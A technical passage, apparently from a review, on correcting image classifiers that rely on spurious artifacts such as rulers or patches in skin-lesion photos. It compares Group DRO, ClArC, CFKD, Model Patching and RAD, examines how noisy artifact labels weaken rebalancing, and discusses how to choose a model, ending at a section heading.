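$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}$$

P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) rescales *v* to length 1 and sets every image's position along it to the average for images without the artifact, *z*:

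$$a' = a - v v^\top (a - z)$$

The later layers then receive the same artifact signal for every image. RR-ClArC (right-reason class artifact compensation) instead retrains the model with a penalty on how strongly its output *f* responds to movement along *v*:

$$\lambda \left( \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v \right)^2$$

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new images. A generator alters each image until the model changes its prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. For example, if the generator brightened a watermark but left an unsmiling mouth alone, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label, "not smiling". These added images tend to fall in the minority groups. The method discards images whose true class did change, then refits the last layer.

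With correct artifact labels, the worst-group test accuracies were:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last layer | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 84.4% |
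| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| **Mean** | **22.3%** | **48.4%** | **35.8%** | **60.5%** | **47.9%** | **63.4%** |

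The researchers' main measure was the mean accuracy of the four groups, which they also used to choose models:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last layer | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 77.1% | 73.9% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 56.3% | 57.5% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 79.6% |
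| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 64.0% | 58.2% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 86.6% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 79.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 77.2% | 76.9% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 87.2% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 72.6% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 83.9% |

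Group DRO more than doubled average worst-group accuracy, but only to 48.4%. It raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 53.9% on symmetric Camelyon17 but lowered it from 7.3% to 4.8% on symmetric Smiling.

CFKD had the highest mean group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favours it because only CFKD had a source of unbiased judgement. That source was a teacher model, trained on data with equal groups, which stood in for a human expert.

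These results come from one ERM model per dataset and have no error bars, so small differences mean little. The four-way tie on Follicles is probably due to the small test set, which has only about 150 images.

### Correcting a model that already fits its data

One of two reasons Delzer and Bender give for the modest gains from Group DRO is that eight images may not represent a group. Giving those images more weight doesn't add the kinds of cases that are missing from them. If a fifth of the cases in a group are of some unusual kind, eight random images have a 17% chance (0.8<sup>8</sup>) of including none of them. For a kind that makes up a tenth of the group, the chance is 43%.

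The other reason is that the ERM model had often fitted its training images before the correction began, so the losses were close to zero and the updates were tiny. They give the same explanation for last-layer retraining, because the model usually classified all 32 images correctly from the start. On Follicles, the model began with 81.6% accuracy on the 372 images, and refitting the last layer raised worst-group test accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. Follicles also had far more images per group, so its result doesn't separate the two reasons.

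Low starting losses don't explain the two extreme Group DRO results. On symmetric Smiling, the ERM model misclassified seven of the eight training images in the worst group (12.5% accuracy). Each misclassified image had a loss of at least 0.69, so starting losses in that group were not low, yet worst-group accuracy fell after Group DRO. On symmetric Camelyon17, the ERM model fitted every training image, and Group DRO still gained almost 45 points.

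The strong ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty could explain the gain on Camelyon17. If the penalty shrinks the parameters until the gap between the two classes' logits halves, a loss of 0.001 rises to 0.031, which is large enough to change the group weights again. Shrinking the parameters takes time, which would fit the several hundred epochs that Group DRO often needed.

The fall on Smiling may be largely due to chance. Mean group accuracy rose by five points on the same dataset. The researchers used that measure to choose the model, with only two validation images from each minority group. When they repeated the experiment with inferred artifact labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 40.8%.

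A team that has the original pretrained network can avoid low starting losses by running Group DRO from it instead of from the fitted ERM model. An early ERM checkpoint is another possible starting point. Pretraining also supplies features that a network could not learn from eight images. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, but Group DRO can reach about 90% accuracy there with a network pretrained on photographs. Delzer and Bender's networks were not pretrained, so their results probably understate what a team with a pretrained network would get.

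### Merging a group or leaving it out

Merging a tiny group with a similar one keeps training stable, but it matters which group is chosen. If a team merges eight minority images with the 392 others of the same class, a model that misclassifies only those eight is still 98% accurate on the merged group. Merging the two minority groups with each other avoids this problem, but it isn't possible when only one exists, as with the ISIC patches.

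The team can also calculate the Group DRO maximum over only the groups that have images. A three-group analysis of ISIC does this, but the model can then learn to classify every lesion with a patch as benign. The team should report the result as the worst of the observed groups and name the group it could not test. Leaving a group with only a few images out of the maximum stops those images from dominating training, but it also removes the protection that Group DRO was meant to provide.

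A more drastic option is to discard every image with the artifact. Removing the 7,420 benign images with a patch leaves 9,905 images in the ISIC training set, none with a patch, so the model can't learn to use patches to predict the class. This removes 43% of the data, including most examples of any kind of mole found mainly in those images. The model also never learns to ignore patches, so its predictions for images with patches are unpredictable after deployment.

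P-ClArC and RR-ClArC keep all the images and can work with an empty group, because they need only one class that includes images both with and without the artifact, as the benign ISIC images do. The main risk is that the estimated direction also contains information about the lesion. For example, if images with a patch are at a different scale, the direction may partly represent scale, and suppressing it could remove useful information. P-ClArC also changes the features of every image, including those without a patch.

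### Collecting the missing images

Real images from the missing group are the best remedy because the team can use them to test the model as well as train it, but waiting for them can be slow. In the ruler dataset, one malignant lesion in ten lacks a ruler, so getting 200 more such images would take about 2,000 new malignant lesions.

Doctors can produce the images much faster if the artifact is removable. They can photograph each suspicious lesion before and after placing the ruler, much as Winkler and colleagues photographed the same lesions with and without ink. The diagnosis is the same in both pictures, so the artifact is the main difference between them. Doctors can't insert a chest drain just to take an X-ray, because a drain is a treatment. The practical option there is to label existing X-rays.

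New images can introduce a new shortcut. If every image of a malignant lesion with a patch comes from one hospital, a network may recognise that hospital's camera instead of learning to ignore patches. The team should collect some images of benign lesions with patches from the same hospital, and preferably images from all four groups.

### Pasting or removing the artifact

A program can cut patches out of benign images and paste them beside malignant lesions. In the ISIC training data, 48% of benign lesions have a patch, so pasting patches onto 883 of the 1,843 malignant images would make patches equally common in both classes. The original diagnosis still applies, as long as the patch doesn't cover the lesion.

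Pasted patches may look different from real ones, perhaps because of a sharp edge or mismatched lighting. If only malignant images have pasted patches, those traces predict malignancy. The results from Le and colleagues are consistent with a model that had learned this difference. Pasting patches onto some benign images with the same program makes the traces appear in both classes. The team should also vary the patches, their positions and their sizes, and keep some patches out of training to test the model on unfamiliar ones.

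The team can instead remove patches from the benign images. The filled-in skin can also leave traces, which would then predict a benign lesion. Filling in a similar area of skin on malignant images can reduce this risk. If the team removes patches from all the training images, it should also remove them from the images the model classifies in use, because patches would otherwise be new to the model. Pasting avoids that step and trains the model directly on examples of malignant lesions with patches.

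### Generating images with Model Patching

Some artifacts, such as a colour tint across the whole picture, are hard to cut out. Goel and colleagues use a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to convert images between the styles of two sets without matched examples. Each network is trained against its own discriminator, a network that tries to detect generated images, and converting an image to the other style and back should return the original.

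Their method first trains the CycleGAN to convert between groups of the same class, then uses the generated images to retrain the classifier. For ISIC, it learned from 100 benign images with a patch and 100 without. The retraining objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[ \max_{z} L_{y,z}(\theta) \right] + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Here *L<sub>y,z</sub>* is the loss for class *y* and artifact status *z*. The first term takes the worst group within each class and averages over the classes, whereas ordinary Group DRO takes the worst group overall. The second term, *L<sub>c</sub>*, penalizes different predictions for versions of the same image. If *f*(*x*) is the prediction for an original image, *f*(*x̃<sub>z</sub>*) the prediction for its generated version with status *z*, *k* the number of versions and *f̄* their average prediction, then each image contributes:

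$$\frac{1}{2}\left[ \frac{1}{k} \sum_{z} \text{KL}\left(f(\tilde{x}_z) \,\|\, \bar{f}\right) + \text{KL}\left(f(x) \,\|\, \bar{f}\right) \right]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first part discourages the model from responding to the patch. The second keeps the predictions for generated images close to those for real ones, which reduces the effect of flaws in the generated images.

The results on ISIC, using a pretrained ResNet-50 and three runs, were:

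| Method | Worst observed group | Malignant lesions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.6% | 65.6% | 0.925 |
| Group DRO | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0.895 |
| Model Patching | 77.5% | 78.9% | 0.925 |

Model Patching improved worst-group accuracy by about 12 points. The ranking was the same when the researchers chose settings by AUC, with 52.9% for ERM, 51.2% for Group DRO and 66.7% for Model Patching. The paper's appendix describes all these figures as validation results. If so, they may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the validation images.

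The gain is weaker evidence of reduced reliance on patches than it appears. The CycleGAN generated only benign images, so the group of malignant lesions with a patch stayed empty throughout training. The improvement was on malignant lesions without a patch, where relying on patches would have helped the model because lesions without a patch are more likely to be malignant.

The AUC was the same as with ERM, so some of the gain may come from the model predicting malignancy more often, which a lower decision threshold could also achieve. But every test image with a patch is benign, so a model that stopped using patches should lose some AUC. The unchanged AUC could therefore mean that the model had become better at recognising the lesions themselves.

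Goel and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images for a separate test. They report that the model's attention moved from the patch to the lesion, and they show an example where it correctly predicts malignancy despite the patch. They don't report accuracy on these images, which would have been the most direct measure of success.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.7% with ERM, 76.9% with ERM and generated images, 83.8% with Group DRO and 89.1% with the full method. Generated images alone helped little. When the researchers replaced the CycleGAN with ordinary augmentation, such as rotations and colour changes, but kept the consistency penalty, the best result was 88.5%. Most of the benefit in the worst group seems to come from the training objective, although the CycleGAN made accuracy more even within each class.

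A CycleGAN needs examples of both groups it converts between, so it can work with the 56 waterbirds on land but can't learn to produce malignant lesions with a patch if the dataset has none. A team could apply the conversion learned from benign images to malignant ones, but the generator might make the lesion look more benign as it adds the patch, which would make the image's label wrong.

CFKD can fill an empty group because it starts from the model's mistakes instead of examples of that group. Delzer and Bender report that in earlier experiments it could reduce a model's bias even when the minority groups had no images. However, someone has to judge the generated images. At four per original, the ruler dataset would need 40,000 judgements, many of them from a dermatologist.

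Errors in generated medical images can also be hard to find. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause because they couldn't tell whether the generated tissue was realistic. Pasting in a ruler or a patch is easier to check because the pixels that show the lesion don't change.

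## Wrong, missing and incomplete artifact labels

Artifact labels can fail in four ways. The person or program assigning them may make errors at random across the dataset, or mostly in one minority group. The team may have labels for only part of the data. The model may also use an artifact that nobody has labelled. These failures affect retraining differently and need different remedies.

### Random errors dilute the minority groups

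Suppose a ruler detector gives each image the wrong artifact label with probability *p*. If a class has *n*<sub>min</sub> images in its minority group and *n*<sub>maj</sub> in its large group, the share of the recorded minority group that really belongs there is:

$$\frac{(1-p)\, n_{\min}}{(1-p)\, n_{\min} + p\, n_{\text{maj}}}$$

In the earlier example, flipping 5% of the ruler labels leaves 280 images labelled "malignant without a ruler", of which 190 (68%) actually lack one. The same error rate makes a much larger share of a smaller group wrong. If only 20 of the 2,000 malignant images lacked a ruler, 118 would be labelled as lacking one, but only 19 of those (16%) would be labelled correctly. The other 99 would come from the 1,980 malignant images with a ruler.

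The next table uses the original dataset again. Its last column shows the odds ratio between ruler and malignancy after the team gives all four recorded groups equal total weight. The ratio is 81 before any balancing.

| Labels flipped | Recorded as malignant without a ruler | Correctly recorded | Share correct | Odds ratio after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 200 | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 216 | 198 | 92% | 1.4 |
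| 5% | 280 | 190 | 68% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 360 | 180 | 50% | 8.4 |
| 20% | 520 | 160 | 31% | 25 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 81 |

For 90% of the images assigned to the group to belong there, the detector can be wrong on at most 1.2% of images. If the group had only 20 true members, the limit would be about 0.1%.

A wrong artifact label gives extra weight to an image that supports the shortcut, so the retrained model drifts back towards the ERM model. It does not teach the model a wrong diagnosis, because a melanoma recorded as having no ruler is still labelled as a melanoma.

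Label errors also lower the loss that Group DRO measures for the worst group. In the earlier example, the loss was 1.5 on malignant lesions without a ruler and 0.1 on those with one. If 68% of the malignant lesions recorded as having no ruler are labeled correctly, that group's average loss is 1.05. If only 16% are, the average is 0.33, and Group DRO gives more weight to benign lesions with a ruler, even though malignant lesions without one have the highest true loss.

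At a 5% error rate, correcting only the labels of the 1,400 images recorded in the two minority groups lowers the odds ratio after balancing from 3.7 to about 1.

### Why balancing loses its effect

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse this dilution for subsampling and reweighting. They assume two equally common classes, and each minority group has a share π<sub>0</sub> of the data. After random flips, each minority group appears to have the share:

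$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right)$$

Balancing equalizes the recorded groups. The share that each minority group really has afterwards is:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\,\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0^{(p)}\right)}$$

The first term counts minority images with the right label, and the second counts minority images recorded in a large group. The total is one quarter when all labels are correct. It falls as errors increase, returning to π<sub>0</sub> at *p* = ½, where the labels are random.

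With π<sub>0</sub> = 0.05 and 5% of the labels flipped, each minority group gets 17% of the weight instead of 25%. The ruler dataset has fewer malignant lesions than benign ones, but a tenth of each class is in its minority group, so balancing gives the same 17%. This corresponds to the odds ratio of 3.7 in the table.

The researchers prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as *p* rises, until it reaches ERM's. Subsampling and reweighting follow the same curve because they minimize the same loss when data is unlimited. The proof covers a linear classifier with a squared loss. It assumes that the features in every group have the same symmetric spread around their mean, and that the differences due to class and artifact are independent in a certain geometric sense. It also assumes that label errors are unrelated to what the image shows, which can easily be false for a real detector.

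### Ignoring the labels with RAD

Stromberg and colleagues' remedy is Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), which needs no artifact labels for the images it trains on. It works on the features that enter the network's last layer:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the unbalanced data with a very strong ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty.
2. Treat the images it misclassifies as the minority.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to all the images, multiplying the loss of the supposed minority by a factor *c*.

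This method resembles Just Train Twice but uses a strong penalty instead of early stopping. The penalty leaves the first classifier with few features, and the researchers argue that these will be the ones linked to the artifact. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 83.5% with an ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty in the first step and 68.4% with an ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty.

The table compares RAD with last-layer retraining on groups balanced by noisy labels. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

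| Dataset | Method | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Subsampling | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | Subsampling | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| MultiNLI | Reweighting | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| MultiNLI | RAD | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
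| CMNIST | Subsampling | 95.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 93.2% |
| CMNIST | Reweighting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| CMNIST | RAD | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

RAD's results at 5% noise are mixed, although the paper's abstract says it beats label-based methods at only that level. RAD beat reweighting but not subsampling on CelebA, subsampling but not reweighting on MultiNLI, and neither on CMNIST. At 10% noise and above, it beat both methods on CelebA and MultiNLI.

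The MultiNLI results fit the theory closely. Refitting the last layer without balancing gave 65.4%, so 10% noise removed almost all the benefit of the labels. But on Waterbirds, reweighting scored 90.9% both with correct labels and with 20% of them flipped. The Waterbirds retraining images were already balanced by background, and when π<sub>0</sub> is one quarter, the formula gives one quarter at every error rate.

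Averaging classifiers from ten random subsamples, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, helped mainly when the labels were correct. In a separate run on CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3% with correct labels, but only from 76.9% to 77.3% with 20% of them flipped.

Stromberg and colleagues conclude that a team that doubts its artifact labels is safest ignoring them. That advice is harder to accept for dermoscopy. RAD works only if the shortcut causes many of the first classifier's errors. In the earlier test on skin lesions, the minority group made up less than 3% of the images chosen from a model's errors. RAD also needed a clean, labelled validation set for tuning, and its developers warn that wrong class labels could badly affect it. For a visible artifact such as a ruler, correcting the labels in the minority groups looks like the better first step.

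### Errors concentrated in one group

A detector that has learned to infer a ruler from malignancy makes most of its errors on malignant lesions without a ruler. The next table compares two ways that 100 label errors could occur in the ruler dataset. In both, the other 99% of labels are correct.

| Error | Recorded as malignant without a ruler | Share correct | Odds ratio after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
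| 100 malignant images without a ruler recorded as having one | 100 | 100% | 0.9 |
| 100 malignant images with a ruler recorded as having none | 300 | 67% | 2.0 |

When the detector misses half of a group's true members, balancing still removes the link between ruler and diagnosis, but the missed images have little influence on training. Each of the 100 images left in the group has a weight of 25, while each missed image has a weight of 1.3. If the detector mostly misses lesions that look clearly malignant, the images left in the group will be unusual.

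Images wrongly assigned to a group leave some of the link in place, but an odds ratio of 2 is far below 81. This fits the earlier Waterbirds experiment, where rebalancing helped even though a program flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contained.

Overall accuracy won't reveal either problem, so the team should check a sample from each recorded group. If the detector has wrongly recorded a ruler in half the malignant images without one, a random 100 images from the group recorded as "malignant with a ruler" will include about five of these errors.

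Delzer and Bender found this kind of concentration in labels from SpRAy, which clusters images by their explanation heatmaps. About 96% of the labels in the symmetric Smiling dataset were correct, but of the 30 images SpRAy put in the group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark, only six (20%) belonged there.

The researchers repeated their corrections with SpRAy labels on the five dataset versions where those labels were usable. The table shows label accuracy in the worst recorded group, then worst-group test accuracy.

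| Dataset | Lowest label accuracy | ERM | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, SpRAy labels | Last layer, true labels | Last layer, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4% | 12.0% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20.0% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 40.8% | 34.1% | 18.8% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5% | 42.1% | 75.6% | 38.6% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
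| Follicles | 63.4% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 59.3% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

On asymmetric Camelyon17, Group DRO scored 75.6% with true labels but 38.6% with SpRAy labels, worse than the unchanged ERM model. Label errors do not seem to explain the drop. About a third of the labels for healthy tissue were wrong, but the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, so these errors hardly affect the balance. Of the 11 images that SpRAy put in the rarest group, nine belonged there. Balancing with these labels would still lower the odds ratio between hospital and cancer from 49 to about 1.3.

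Chance in model selection is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers had only two validation images per minority group, and the validation labels also came from SpRAy. Group DRO did better with SpRAy labels than with true labels on Smiling, where the SpRAy labels were worst. On symmetric Squares, where only about three SpRAy labels in 1,000 were wrong, switching from true to SpRAy labels raised the worst-group accuracy of RR-ClArC, the method that penalizes sensitivity to the artifact, from 53.6% to 75.2%. Because accuracy can change that much when the labels are almost identical, any single comparison is weak evidence. Averaged over the five datasets, Group DRO scored 51.2% with true labels and 48.7% with SpRAy labels.

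### Labels that only approximate the artifact

A team may have recorded something related to the artifact, such as which camera took each picture. If the camera matches the presence of a ruler in 90% of the images in every group, using it as the label has the same effect as flipping 10% of the ruler labels.

The earlier CelebA experiment by Sagawa and colleagues shows that Group DRO can tolerate such a substitute. They used lipstick labels in place of gender and added four irrelevant labels. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, about eight points lower than with exact groups, but this was still 84% of the improvement over ERM that exact groups gave.

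The direction of the errors may be part of the reason. Few men wear lipstick, so the groups of blond people without lipstick probably included nearly all the blond men, diluted by many blond women. The experiment changed the main label and added irrelevant ones at the same time, so it can't show which change caused the eight-point drop.

Irrelevant labels would be riskier in a dataset much smaller than CelebA. In the ruler dataset, four extra yes-or-no labels would split the 200 malignant lesions without a ruler into 16 groups of about 12 images each.

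### Labels for part of the data

When only some images have artifact labels, the worst option is to let the software mark the rest as "no ruler". Suppose the team has labelled a random tenth of the ruler dataset. The group recorded as "malignant without a ruler" would then have 1,820 images, but only 200 of them (11%) would actually lack a ruler. Balancing the recorded groups would still leave an odds ratio of 14 between rulers and malignancy.

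Training only on the labelled tenth avoids these errors, but the training set then has only 20 malignant lesions without a ruler. Pseudo-labelling is usually a better compromise. The team trains a model on the labelled images to predict the artifact, uses its predictions to label the rest, and runs Group DRO on all the images.

*BARACK* (2022) tests this pseudo-labelling approach and finds that it achieves substantially better worst-group and average accuracy than running Group DRO on the labelled subset alone. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 training images, 16 labelled images per group were enough to beat methods that use no group information. As the number of labelled images grew, worst-group accuracy approached that of Group DRO with all the labels.

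In one comparison across four test settings, the predicted groups were correct for 83.5% to 94.6% of examples on average, and for 67.9% to 91.5% in the worst group.

Spread Spurious Attribute takes its labels from the validation set. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) describes how the method uses part of that set to predict the misleading attribute in the training data, then minimizes the worst-group loss as Group DRO does. Jo and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on label noise, list its worst-group accuracy beside that of Group DRO with every training label:

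| Dataset | Spread Spurious Attribute | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| CelebA | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| CMNIST | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| CivilComments | 69.9% | 69.0% |

The validation set has about a ninth of the CelebA portraits in the training and validation sets combined, so labeling only that set saves many labels. But it still includes 182 blond men. A dermoscopy team with 20 examples of its rarest group should expect a less reliable predictor, and should choose images to label from each class separately to find more examples of that group.

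### Uncertain labels and uncertain groups

An artifact detector usually gives a probability, and rounding it to "ruler" or "no ruler" discards the uncertainty. A team could instead count an image with a 70% chance of showing a ruler as 0.7 of an image in the group with rulers and 0.3 in the group without. Ghosal and Li (2023) developed a form of DRO that uses such probabilistic group membership, as discussed in the related work of *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*.

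The latter paper deals with a different uncertainty. It takes the group labels as correct but allows for the images within a group to differ between training and use. For each training example (*x*, *y*), its algorithm searches for a nearby example (*x*′, *y*′) that maximizes a penalized loss:

$$\ell(x', y'; \theta) - \gamma \, c\big((x, y), (x', y')\big)$$

The function *c* measures how far the example has moved, and γ sets the penalty for moving it. Group DRO then uses these penalized losses to update the group weights.

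The experiments used census records grouped by race and income, and changed the mix of education levels between training and testing. The approach reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.3%, compared with 56.1% for Group DRO, though the standard deviations over ten runs were 6.1 and 3.9 points. It may help when rulers look different in a new clinic. It does not directly correct wrong artifact labels, because an image recorded in the wrong group stays there.

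### Wrong diagnoses in the minority groups

Wrong diagnoses do more harm than wrong artifact labels because they train the model to give wrong answers. In Jo and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, flipping 20% of the class labels lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 89.3% to 59.5%. Stromberg and colleagues' reweighted models lost only about seven points on the same dataset when 20% of the artifact labels were flipped. The gap is large, although the two studies used different training methods. Jo and colleagues expect Spread Spurious Attribute to be sensitive to wrong class labels too, because it relies on Group DRO.

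The errors do even more damage in the minority groups. Jo and colleagues tested KNN-RAD, a method that uses similar images to correct class labels before last-layer retraining. When 10% of minority-group labels were wrong, its worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on CelebA. When 60% were wrong, it fell to 7.5% and 63.7%, although only about 3% of all Waterbirds labels and 0.5% of all CelebA labels were wrong. Once most labels in a group are wrong, a mislabelled image's neighbours are likely to have the same wrong label, so the method is unlikely to correct it.

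The paper's own method, which weights training images by their similarity to correctly labelled minority images, still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA at the 60% level. It requires a clean validation set with examples from the relevant groups, and the paper leaves missing validation groups as an open problem.

This pattern of errors is plausible in dermoscopy. A doctor who doesn't suspect melanoma has little reason to measure the lesion or send it for biopsy, so a missed melanoma is likely to enter the dataset as a benign lesion without a ruler. If this happened to 60% of the 200 malignant lesions without a ruler, only 1.2% of the dataset's diagnoses would be wrong, but the group would shrink to 80 images, and the model would be trained to classify the other 120 as benign. Correcting the ruler labels can't fix this, so the team needs biopsy results or follow-up for a sample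 of the lesions that doctors judged harmless.

### Artifacts nobody has labelled

Small datasets can contain shortcuts that arise by chance. The black bar that SpRAy picked out in Delzer and Bender's tissue images appeared only on healthy tissue in their sample. If an artifact appears in five images, each equally likely to come from either class, the chance that all five come from the same class is about 6%. With 20 such artifacts, the chance that at least one appears in only one class is 72%.

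Without labels for the black bar, Delzer and Bender could not measure its effect on accuracy. One option in such cases is GEORGE, which clusters a network's features and uses the clusters as groups for DRO, according to *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*. The same paper notes that methods without group labels perform considerably worse than those that use them. Clusters may also reflect harmless differences, such as skin tone or body site, so a person still has to check them.

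Removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose surgical ink appears on 50% of malignant lesions without a ruler, 20% of malignant lesions with a ruler, and 5% of all benign lesions. Ink might be more common on malignant lesions without a ruler because some doctors mark lesions instead of measuring them. In the original data, 23% of malignant lesions have ink, and the odds ratio between ink and malignancy is 5.7. Giving the ruler groups equal weight raises the share of malignant lesions with ink to 35% and the odds ratio to 10.

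Balancing can also lower the odds ratio. If only 5% of the malignant lesions without a ruler had ink, it would fall from 4.3 to 2.7.

Ink also becomes more useful to the model when the ruler stops being informative. In the first example, ink lowers the best possible average loss by only 0.02 if the model can use the ruler. After balancing with weights that keep a fifth of the total weight on malignant lesions, ink lowers the loss by 0.06 for a model that ignores the ruler, which is almost three times as much.

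It is less certain whether real networks respond this way. The earlier results on car images with two shortcuts show that Group DRO can do worse than methods that train without shortcut labels when only one shortcut is labelled, but they don't show whether reliance on the other shortcut grew. The experiments with skin patches each targeted a single artifact, so they don't answer the question for dermoscopy.

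A team can check its own group weights before retraining. It labels ink in about 200 images from each of the four ruler groups, then calculates the odds ratio between ink and malignancy, first with the original group proportions and then with the new weights. If the ratio rises noticeably, the team should label ink in the rest of the training set and include it in the groups.

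## Tuning and choosing a model

Retraining produces many candidate models because the team tries several penalties and group-size adjustments and can stop each run at any epoch. The team picks the model with the best score on the validation images, so the choice depends on which score it uses.

### Three scores for the same models

Suppose the team trains Group DRO on the ruler dataset with a weak, a medium and a strong penalty, and gets these validation accuracies:

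| Group | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without a ruler | 98% | 93% | 88% |
| Benign with a ruler | 55% | 88% | 84% |
| Malignant without a ruler | 40% | 76% | 82% |
| Malignant with a ruler | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| **Average accuracy** | **93%** | **92%** | **87%** |
| **Mean group accuracy** | **72%** | **87%** | **85%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | **40%** | **76%** | **82%** |

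The weak penalty gives the highest average accuracy, but that model misses 60% of the malignant lesions without a ruler. Mean group accuracy, which weights the four groups equally, is highest with the medium penalty, and worst-group accuracy is highest with the strong one. Either the medium or the strong penalty would be a reasonable choice.

Average accuracy can mislead a team deciding whether to use the group-size adjustment. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by about six points but lowered average accuracy by about three, so a team looking only at the average would have left it out. The stopping time also matters, because worst-group accuracy can peak early and then decline, as Idrissi and colleagues found with Group DRO and both forms of reweighting.

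Delzer and Bender chose their uncorrected ERM models by average validation accuracy, as a developer unaware of the shortcut would. On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, the chosen model scored 99.0% on the validation images, but its worst-group accuracy on the test images was 9.2%.

### Group labels matter most for choosing

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much choosing by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy. For each method, they picked the best combination of settings and the best epoch in two ways. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over their four datasets.

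| Method | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Subsampling by class | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Reweighting by class | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Reweighting by group | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Subsampling by group | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

Switching from ERM to Group DRO, which uses group labels in training, adds about seven points whichever way the model is chosen. Using group labels to choose the model adds about 15 points with either method. ERM with group labels only for validation (73.5%) also beats Group DRO with group labels only for training (65.6%). The researchers conclude that group labels matter most for choosing a model.

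The loss from choosing a model by average accuracy depends on the range of settings searched. The paper's search covered penalties from 0.0001 to 1 and three learning rates, so it included many poor models that could be chosen this way. The loss would probably be smaller with a narrower search.

These benchmarks also have far more validation images from rare groups than most teams will have. The smallest validation group has 133 images in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA. With the training proportions, the Waterbirds validation set would have had about 14 waterbirds on land, but Sagawa and colleagues balanced its backgrounds to compare methods with stable settings. They warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier.

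### How few images make the choice unreliable

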